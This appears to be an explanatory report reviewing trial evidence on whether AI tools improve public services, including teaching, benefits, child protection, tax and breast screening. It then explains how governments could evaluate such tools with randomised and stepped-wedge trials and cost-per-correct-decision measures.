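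Spending much less time on notes may not let a clinic see more patients. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* describes simulated appointments in which AI cut the share of time spent on documentation from 36% to 11%, but the appointments were not significantly shorter.

The clearest time saving comes from a trial of 259 teachers in 68 English secondary schools, described in the Education Endowment Foundation's *Teachers using ChatGPT*. One group received ChatGPT and a guide to using it, while the other planned lessons without generative AI. The foundation's *ChatGPT in lesson preparation* reports that over ten weeks in the summer of 2024, the ChatGPT group spent 56.2 minutes a week on planning, 31% less than the comparison group's 81.5 minutes. A panel that did not know how the teachers had made their materials found no difference in quality.

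The recorded times could be biased because the teachers logged their own and knew which group they were in, although a weekly diary is more reliable than a guess at the end of a trial. The teachers also used ChatGPT less as the weeks went on, according to *ChatGPT in lesson preparation* by NFER, which evaluated the trial. The saving of 25 minutes a week is about what users in the British Copilot trial reported saving every day. The main results cover planning time and materials, not whether pupils learned more or less.

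Teachers saved time and police officers did not, possibly because teachers had less to check. Teachers mostly used ChatGPT to write quiz questions and find ideas for activities, and they could ignore a bad idea at once. An officer has to compare every sentence of a report with what happened.

The type of task also mattered in a randomised trial with 143 staff at the Central Bank of Ireland. *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025) found that AI could bring significant gains in quality and efficiency, and was better suited to understanding documents than to complex data analysis. Similarly, when Britain's Department for Business and Trade timed a few civil servants, Copilot helped them summarise reports but not work in Excel.

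### More accurate advice, at the same speed

Staff may also give better answers with AI even if they don't work faster. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested 125 caseworkers from nonprofits in Los Angeles who help people apply for food benefits and other programmes. Each caseworker answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the food benefit rules. A randomly chosen 31 worked alone, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers prepared the suggestions in advance to control how often the chatbot was right, from 53% to 100% of the time.

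Caseworkers without chatbot suggestions got 49% of the questions right, and those with suggestions averaged 70%. Suggestions from the best chatbots, which were right at least 96% of the time, raised the score to 76%. Both groups of caseworkers took a median of about 38 seconds a question.

Wrong suggestions did a lot of damage. The next table covers 35 questions for which some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion.

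| Suggestion | Share of caseworkers' answers that were right |
|---|---|
| None | 38% |
| Correct | 73% |
| Wrong | 19% |

On easy questions, a correct suggestion raised accuracy from 75% to 85%, but a wrong one cut it by about two-thirds. At those rates, a chatbot has to be right more than 80% of the time on easy questions to raise accuracy overall. This threshold is rough because only four of the questions were easy. A real chatbot for caseworkers, built by the company Nava, correctly answered 85% of the multiple-choice questions and 76% of a smaller set of free-response questions.

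The caseworkers could not tell a good chatbot from a bad one. The correlation between the chatbot's actual accuracy and their estimate of it was 0.04, or practically zero. They therefore also ignored much good advice. Even with a chatbot that was always right, they answered only 65% of the hard questions correctly. A better model would help them less than its accuracy suggests, unless they could tell when to trust it.

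The experiment probably overstates the benefit in practice. Gosciak and colleagues asked participants not to look anything up, although caseworkers normally can, and participants did not have to spend time writing questions to the chatbot. The researchers also did not measure whether clients received the right benefits. In a 14-week pilot of a real chatbot in Los Angeles, use tended to decline over time, according to Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*.

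### Deciding which cases need attention

Some of the strongest evidence that AI can improve people's lives comes from child protection. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, studied a large county in Colorado where teams of about six social workers meet every weekday morning to review reports of possible child abuse or neglect. They can send an investigator to only about 30% of the families. An AI tool gave each child a score from 1 to 20 to predict whether the authorities would remove the child from home within two years. The score was based mainly on the family's past contact with child protection services.

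Over 17 months, the researchers randomly assigned the households of 4,681 children so that the teams could see scores for some families and not for others. The researchers then checked hospital records for the 3,431 children whose cases arrived in the first year. Children in the comparison group averaged 0.21 injury-related hospital visits, and access to the tool reduced this by 0.06, or 29%. The standard error of 0.024 implies a 95% confidence interval from about 6% to 51%, so the tool probably helped, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

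The teams investigated about the same share of families with the tool as without it, but they chose the families better. Children with high scores were no more likely to be investigated, so the teams were not simply following the scores. Their meeting notes suggest that they used the score as a quick summary of the family's history, which let them concentrate on the new allegation.

Their discussions did not become significantly shorter. An evaluation that measured only staff time would have concluded that the tool had achieved nothing.

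Grimon and Mills had not planned in advance to limit the hospital analysis to the first year, which gave them some freedom to choose a favourable result. However, the main findings held when they included everyone. Hospital visits with a confirmed diagnosis of maltreatment barely changed, but these diagnoses were so rare that the trial could easily have missed an effect.

The tool cost about $280,000 over two years. The researchers estimate that it prevented serious harm to about 20 children. Using a published lifetime cost of $250,000 per victim of maltreatment, they value this at $5m, of which $1.25m would be savings for government. This assumes that all 20 children would otherwise have been victims, but the government would recover the cost of the tool even if only five would have been. The savings would reach schools, courts and public health insurance over many years, so the child protection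 agency's own budget would show only the cost.

A second randomised trial also found benefits. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, studied 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County over 14 months. When supervisors could see a risk score, children at the highest predicted risk received more services and more foster-care placements, and there were fewer later reports of maltreatment. Foster care is expensive, so a tool like this can raise spending because it works. Later reports are a weaker measure than hospital visits, since they depend on somebody noticing and reporting a problem.

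Neither trial found that the scores widened racial disparities. In Colorado, the tool reduced investigations of Black children with low scores, although only about 170 children in the trial were recorded as Black. Grimon and Mills note that earlier work on a similar tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, also found smaller disparities. That work, now published as Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, was not randomised.

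Algorithms can also make worse choices than people. In Senegal, tax inspectors selected half of the country's annual audits, and a risk-scoring formula selected the other half. *Algorithms and Bureaucrats*, by Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, found that inspectors were 17 percentage points less likely to carry out the audits the formula chose. Those audits also uncovered 47% less evasion and were less cost-effective. Another version of the paper puts the shortfall in detected evasion at 89%, so its size is unclear, but the inspectors did better in both versions. They had expertise that the available data could not replace. The formula did not use machine learning, but the researchers estimate that machine learning would have raised detected evasion only moderately.

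### A fraud model that saves some cash

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions has made small cash savings with a machine-learning model that flags requests for Universal Credit advances, which are repayable payments to people waiting for their first benefit. Officials review the flagged requests. The model directly saved less than £5m over three years by identifying about 7,000 requests that officials rejected, according to Civil Service World.

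The Department for Work and Pensions compares its model with random selection, a sensible counterfactual, by having officials review a random sample of requests as well as those the model flags. The department's *Universal Credit Advances Model* reports that the model is about three times better than random selection at identifying fraud risk. How useful this is depends on how common fraud is. If officials would reject 2% of randomly chosen requests (an invented figure), they would reject about 6% of flagged ones, and about 94 of every 100 people flagged would face an extra check on a request that officials would not reject.

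The savings come to less than £1.7m a year, about the cost of 33 staff at £50,000 each. The model loses money if building it, running it and reviewing its referrals costs more than that. In April 2026 the department did not say whether the savings had exceeded the cost, though it sent MPs an assessment of the model's effectiveness in July.

A before-and-after comparison would greatly overstate the model's effect. The National Audit Office found suspected fraud of £98m to £147m in the first year and a half of online applications. By 2024–25 the department put the annual figure at no more than £60m, but it attributes most of the improvement to other controls.

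Reviews by people have saved much more. The department estimates that its Targeted Case Review, in which staff check existing Universal Credit claims, saved £581m by March 2025, according to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025). The programme had around 6,000 staff by then, according to the same office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*. At £50,000 each, they would cost £300m a year, so the net saving is much smaller than £581m.

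The model also makes more errors for some groups than for others. It is more likely to flag people aged 35 and over than younger people, but officials are less likely to find those referrals correct. It also flags foreign nationals more often than British ones. The IMA (2026), which monitors the rights of EU citizens in Britain, says the department has shown it that the model does not use nationality as a risk factor. The model could still flag foreign nationals more often if it relies on other information that differs between the two groups.

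### Replacing an expert's work

The best evidence that AI can do part of an expert's job comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the MASAI trial, AI support let one radiologist read many of the mammograms alone and cut radiologists' screen-reading workload by 44%, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*.

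The researchers published that figure in 2023, before they knew whether the AI was missing cancers. They had randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or the usual double reading, and they followed the women to count *interval cancers*, which appear after a clear screening result and before the next appointment. HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without.

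The interval cancer rates correspond to about 82 cancers in the group screened with AI and 93 in the group screened by double reading. Some coverage described this as a 12% reduction, but a gap of 11 could easily arise by chance. The researchers had designed the trial to test whether AI was better than double reading or acceptably close to it, and AI met that standard. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) also found that screening with AI detected a larger share of cancers, with no increase in the rate of false alarms.

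The hospitals screened women at least as well with much less of their radiologists' time, which is a real productivity gain, but the cash saving may still be modest. Screening 100,000 women would normally take 200,000 readings, so a 44% cut would save 88,000. At an illustrative rate of 50 readings an hour, that would free about 1,760 hours, or roughly one full-time post. Software at £1 a scan, also an illustrative figure, would cost £100,000, which could use up much of the saving. But a hospital that can't recruit radiologists may value the extra capacity far more than the cash.

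In *Discretion versus algorithms*, Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026) randomly varied how much officials and algorithms contributed to valuing properties for tax in Senegal's capital, then compared the results with valuations by real estate assessors. Algorithms were significantly more accurate than officials and distributed the tax more fairly. Fully rule-based valuation also worked better than a mixture of rules and official judgement. The officials' errors came mainly from limited knowledge of property values, not from collusion with owners. People who owed tax did not mind whether an algorithm had made the decision.

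### What the researchers measured

The studies are hard to rank because they measured different things. A dash in the next table means the study's main results don't include that measure.

| Use of AI | Staff time | Work completed | Quality of the work | Outcome for people | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment questions, Colorado | No clear change | – | No clear change | – | – |
| Police reports, New Hampshire | No clear change | – | – | – | – |
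| Lesson planning, England | 31% less | – | No difference found | – | – |
| Food benefit questions, Los Angeles | No clear change | – | 21 points more accurate | – | – |
| Child protection, Colorado | No clear change | Same rate of investigations | Better choice of families | 29% fewer injury visits | $280,000 over two years |
| Tax audits, Senegal | – | Fewer audits carried out | Less evasion found | – | Less cost-effective |
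| Benefit advances, UK | – | About 7,000 requests rejected | Three times better than random | – | Under £5m saved, before costs |
| Breast screening, Sweden | 44% less reading | – | More cancers found | Interval cancers no worse | – |
| Property valuation, Senegal | – | – | More accurate | Fairer tax | – |

None of these results shows a smaller wage bill. The Danish study of chatbot users did check official records of hours and pay, and found no measurable change. Simulations can estimate savings where there are no trials, as *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) does for American food benefits, but they rely on assumptions about how staff would respond to the tool.

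### What the successful uses have in common

In the most successful uses, staff repeatedly made the same kind of decision, and researchers could check those decisions against evidence from outside the office, such as hospital records or professional valuations. The AI also helped with a shortage of time or knowledge. Swedish hospitals needed radiologists' time, Senegalese officials lacked knowledge of property values, and social workers had only minutes to understand a family's history.

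The tax audits in Senegal also involved repeated decisions with a measurable result, but the inspectors already had the expertise. Colorado's unemployment adjudicators helped design their tool, yet it saved them no measurable time, so involving staff in the design is not enough either.

Most of the successes did not involve language models. The child protection score came from a fairly simple statistical model, and the AI in the Swedish trial analysed images. These trials don't show that language models can't help, partly because the ones tested are now old and partly because they were used for less promising tasks. When AI drafts a police report, an officer still has to read all of it, whereas a radiologist whose reading is no longer needed can spend the time on other patients.

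Removing the human step saves the most time, but it is safe only where people add little to the AI's answer. In Senegal, officials' judgement made the property valuations worse. In Colorado, reviewers strongly preferred question drafts edited by adjudicators to those written by the AI alone. Grimon and Mills estimate that social workers who had the algorithm's score protected children at least as well as the algorithm alone would have, though this comparison is imprecise. The social workers also knew what the caller had just reported, which was not an input to the algorithm.

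## What evidence would show that AI improves a public service?

The most convincing evidence would come from giving an AI tool to randomly chosen offices and comparing them with the rest on correct decisions, paid hours and full cost. Few announcements of AI savings are based on a comparison like this.

### A ladder of claims

The claim that AI "works" can mean at least five things, and each needs its own evidence.

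| Claim | Evidence it needs | Why the next claim may still be false |
|---|---|---|
| Staff like the tool | A survey that most users answer, plus usage logs | People can like a tool that saves no time |
| A task is faster | Timings of staff with and without the tool, including checking | Cases may still wait at another step |
| Cases finish faster at equal quality | Completion dates, and decisions marked by experts who don't know which involved AI | The office may pay for the same hours, plus the tool |
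| The service costs less or does more | Payroll hours, full costs and total output | The office may have cut costs by turning people away |
| Citizens are better off | Correct payments, better health or fewer reoffences, including among people who gave up | – |

In Colorado, all eight unemployment adjudicators called their drafting tool useful, although it saved no measurable time. Even when a tool does save time, output may not increase, as an invented example in the Evaluation Task Force's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* shows. Civil servants with an AI tool write a ministerial briefing in 3 hours 15 minutes, compared with 4 hours 55 minutes without it, at about the same quality. But people in both groups complete about five briefings each during the test. The tool saves more than eight hours per person, and the results don't show how that time was used.

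Lower spending doesn't prove that citizens are better off. Indiana's automated welfare system would have appeared to save money partly because fewer people received benefits. A tool can also help citizens without saving staff time, as in the child protection trial in Colorado.

The Department for Business and Trade's Copilot evaluation covered satisfaction and time savings, but the department was still evaluating value for money when it published the results, according to *Discover DBT's M365 Copilot evaluation report* (Thomas and Woolgar, 2025).

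Departments also track whether a project's expected benefits appear, which HM Treasury's *Magenta Book* (2026), the government's central guide to evaluation, calls "benefits management". This tracking doesn't show what caused the benefits. If the benefits office decides 8% more claims after buying an AI tool, its tracker will record the increase even if newly recruited caseworkers produced all of it. To find out how much the tool contributed, the office has to compare the result with what would have happened without it.

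### Choosing staff or offices at random

The Evaluation Task Force, a joint unit of the Treasury and the Cabinet Office, tells departments to consider experiments before other methods. AI tools suit experiments because a department can give a licence to one person and not to another.

In the simplest experiment, randomly chosen staff get the tool and the rest work without it. With enough people, the two groups will be similar in skill, enthusiasm and everything else, so any later difference in their work probably comes from the tool. This assumes the tool doesn't affect colleagues who lack it, but a caseworker might use it to summarise a letter for the person at the next desk. If a third of the comparison group got the full benefit this way, a true gain of 10% would look like 6.5%.

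When caseworkers with and without the tool share a queue, comparing them can overstate the tool's benefit. Those with the tool may finish early and take more claims, so their colleagues may run out. The comparison would then show a gain even if the team as a whole decided no more claims than before.

When everyone already has the tool, the department can still measure its effect by offering training to a random half of the staff. Suppose training raises the share who use the tool from 40% to 70%, and raises average output by 1.5%. If training raised output only by getting more people to use the tool, then the tool raised those extra users' output by an average of 5% (1.5% ÷ 0.3). That estimate would be too high if the training also taught people better ways to work without AI.

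Assigning the tool to whole offices prevents most sharing between colleagues but leaves fewer units to compare. With six offices, one bad manager could determine the result. Hargreaves, Prost and colleagues (2015) explain in *How important is randomisation in a stepped wedge trial?* that matching similar sites before randomising makes small groups more comparable.

Offices can also affect each other. Suppose they all send claimants to the same medical assessors, who see 500 people a week. If the offices with AI prepare files sooner and fill 275 of the appointments, the others get only 225. The trial would show a 22% gain, although the service still completes 500 claims a week.

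### Rolling out in random order

Departments often introduce a tool in stages, and they can turn this into an experiment by choosing the order at random. In a *stepped-wedge trial*, every office starts without the tool, and groups of offices receive it at regular intervals until all of them have it. According to *Five questions to consider before conducting a stepped wedge trial*, this is a valid option when a phased roll-out is inevitable, and it provides better evidence than most evaluations without randomisation.

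The main risk is mistaking a general trend for an effect of the tool, because most of the data without the tool come from the early months. Suppose three groups of offices start using a useless tool in February, March and April respectively. Output in all of them grows by three percentage points a month from January, because new recruits are learning the job. A simple comparison of all the months with and without the tool would make the tool appear to raise output by about 5%.

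Evaluators can avoid mistaking a trend over time for the tool's effect by comparing offices within the same month. But Hemming, Taljaard and Forbes, in *Proceedings of the First International Conference on Stepped Wedge Trial Design* (2016), cite a review in which 67% of published stepped-wedge trials didn't adjust for trends. The stepped-wedge design also assumes that offices don't change their behaviour while they wait for the tool, for example by holding back difficult claims until it arrives.

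### Comparing similar offices before and after

If some offices already have the tool but were not chosen at random, evaluators can compare the change in their results with the change at similar offices without it. This method is called *difference-in-differences*. Suppose the offices with the tool went from 100 decisions a week to 112, while the others went from 100 to 107. The estimated effect is the difference between those gains, or five decisions a week.

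That estimate is right only if the offices with the tool would also have gained seven without it. HM Treasury's *Magenta Book Annex A* explains that evaluators first check whether the two groups moved in parallel before the tool arrived. This check can't rule out a change that came at the same time as the tool, such as a new manager who volunteered for the pilot and also reorganised the team. Matching offices on size and caseload helps, but evaluators can match only on recorded characteristics, which rarely include a manager's energy.

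### A trial in 60 offices

Suppose a benefits agency has 60 local offices with 50 staff each. It wants to buy an AI tool that transcribes interviews with claimants and drafts the notes. The figures below are illustrative.

The agency pairs offices of similar size and past output, then tosses a coin to decide which office in each pair gets the tool first. Thirty offices get it in January and the other 30 in July. The agency counts everyone in a January office, including staff who never open the tool, because it wants to measure the effect of equipping a whole office. Each office keeps a fixed share of medical appointments, so faster offices can't take them from the others. If a shortage of appointments is what limits output, the trial may correctly show no increase.

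The agency uses each office's records from the previous year as a baseline. The primary outcome is decisions per paid hour from January to June, with complicated claims counting for more than simple renewals. The hours come from payroll and include overtime and temporary agency staff, so they cover the time people spend checking AI notes. The agency registers this measure in advance so that nobody can switch to a more flattering one later. HM Treasury's *Summary of Magenta Book Updates* (2026) encourages this where proportionate. The agency also logs how long staff take to finish each note. If staff finish notes faster but decisions per hour don't rise, the agency knows that the gain was lost at a later stage.

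To measure quality, experienced caseworkers from elsewhere re-decide 100 randomly chosen claims from each office, or 6,000 in total. They don't know which offices have the AI tool, and the agency puts all the notes into the same format so that the AI's style doesn't reveal it. Offices with and without the tool record their interviews, with claimants' consent, so that the caseworkers can check the notes for missing or invented details.

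The agency also counts complaints and successful appeals about decisions from those six months, and continues counting for a year. Appeals alone are a poor measure of errors because, as the Evaluation Task Force points out, some people who are wrongly refused never appeal, and people who are overpaid have little reason to. The agency also counts the cost of licences, training, technical support, connecting the tool to the case system, and correcting errors, even when a tribunal pays for the correction. It reports claimants' time separately.

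A rough formula gives the smallest gain that the trial could reliably detect:

> smallest detectable gain ≈ 2.8 × *s* × √(2 ÷ *n*)

Here *n* is the number of offices in each group, and *s* is the variation in output per hour between offices that the baseline doesn't explain. The factor of 2.8 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gain of that size, using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Suppose output per hour typically varies by 15% between offices, and adjusting for last year's records reduces this to 9%. With 30 offices in each group, the smallest detectable gain is about 6.5%. Without the baseline, it would be nearly 11%.

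If interview notes take 15% of paid hours and the tool halves that time, offices could decide about 8% more claims, which the trial would probably detect. But if staff used only half of the freed time for decisions, the gain would be about 4%, probably too small for it to detect.

Even a much smaller gain could pay for the tool, because a £277 Copilot licence costs about 0.6% as much as a £50,000 post. If the trial estimated a gain of 1%, give or take about 4.5 percentage points, that would be strong evidence against a supplier's claim of 10%, but it wouldn't show whether the tool covered its cost.

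The quality sample could detect a rise in the error rate from 6% to about 8%, though the rise would have to be slightly larger if some offices are generally more careful than others. A smaller rise could go unnoticed, so the agency should decide beforehand how many extra errors it would accept. HM Treasury wants departments to publish calculations like these.

### The cost of a correct decision

Speed, errors and spending can be combined in one measure:

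> net cost per correct decision = (staff + AI tool + correcting errors − savings elsewhere) ÷ decisions that were right first time

In the next example, a tool lets an office decide 10% more claims with the same staff, but the error rate rises from 6% to 10%. Each error costs £500 to correct, and the tool saves nothing elsewhere.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions a year | 10,000 | 11,000 |
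| Staff | £2,600,000 | £2,600,000 |
| AI tool, training and support | – | £50,000 |
| Wrong decisions | 600 | 1,100 |
| Correcting errors | £300,000 | £550,000 |
| Total cost | £2,900,000 | £3,200,000 |
| Decisions right first time | 9,400 | 9,900 |
| Net cost per correct decision | £309 | £323 |

Each correct decision costs about 5% more than before, although an office that looked only at staff costs would report that the cost of a decision had fallen from £260 to £236. The tool would lower the cost of a correct decision only if the error rate stayed below about 8.4%, and the 60-office trial would have a reasonable chance of detecting a rise to that level.

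The number of errors should come from the blind-marked sample. If the office counted only the errors it discovered, its figures would improve whenever it missed one. The formula also leaves out the harm to claimants. With AI, the office makes 500 more correct decisions and 500 more wrong ones, and somebody wrongly refused may lose their home.

### Are trials too slow and too expensive?

Trials can be fairly cheap when they use records the agency already keeps. If marking takes an hour per claim at £25 an hour, the 6,000 claims cost £150,000. Two analysts for a year might cost another £100,000, bringing the total to £250,000, or about 0.17% of the yearly wage bill for the agency's 3,000 staff. Starting half the licences six months later would also save about £208,000 in fees. If the tool works, 30 offices lose half a year of its benefits, but some of them would have had to wait in any phased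 roll-out.

A stronger objection is that AI changes too fast, since a supplier may replace the model before the agency has finished analysing the results. But the Evaluation Task Force notes that some randomised trials take only a few months, and it recommends repeating evaluations as a tool changes. When a new model arrives, the agency can give it to a random half of the offices first and use the same records and analysis again. If the original tool raised output by 7% and the new model adds 3%, the combined gain is about 10%. The margin of error grows with each trial, though, from about 4.5 percentage points after one to about 6.4 after two.

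A trial can remain useful after the model it tested is retired. If the trial found that AI sped up note-taking but decisions per hour did not rise because claims were waiting for medical assessments, a better note-taking tool probably won't raise that rate until the agency hires more assessors.

A 60-office trial would be excessive for a prototype. The National Audit Office calls it a "major flaw" to judge experiments by the same value-for-money test as established technology. J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised trials, likewise recommends in *An AI evaluation framework for the development sector* starting with whether the AI behaves as intended and not demanding impact evaluations too early. But a department planning a large roll-out will be spending enough to justify a proper test first. A council with only one office could randomise days or cases, or run a trial jointly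 with other councils.

Poor planning may be a bigger obstacle to evaluation than cost, because once every office has the tool, no comparison group remains. The Evaluation Task Force (2026) reports that the share of major government projects with good evaluation plans rose from 8% in 2019 to over 34% in 2025, but it still considers the amount and quality of evaluation insufficient. It plans to attach evaluation conditions to funding in the 2027 Spending Review. If those conditions required large AI projects to randomise their roll-out, they would probably do more than further guidance, because departments would have to comply to get the money.

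### Questions to ask about an announced saving

The National Audit Office suggests that audit committees, which oversee how public bodies manage risk and money, ask how a pilot's success will be measured and how the evidence will decide whether to stop, expand or redesign it. It also wants them to ask about the effects on work outside the pilot. Readers of a government announcement can ask similar questions:

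- Did a clock or a system log measure the time saved, or did users estimate it?
- Who was in the comparison group, and how did the department choose them?
- Did the service complete more cases, or did staff only finish one task sooner?
- Who checked for errors, and did they know which cases involved AI?
- Which post, contract or overtime bill has the department cut, and when?
- Does the figure subtract the cost of the tool, training, checking and correcting mistakes?
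- Has any work moved to citizens, courts, charities or another public body?
- Which version of the tool produced the result, and do staff still use it?
- What result would have led the department to stop?
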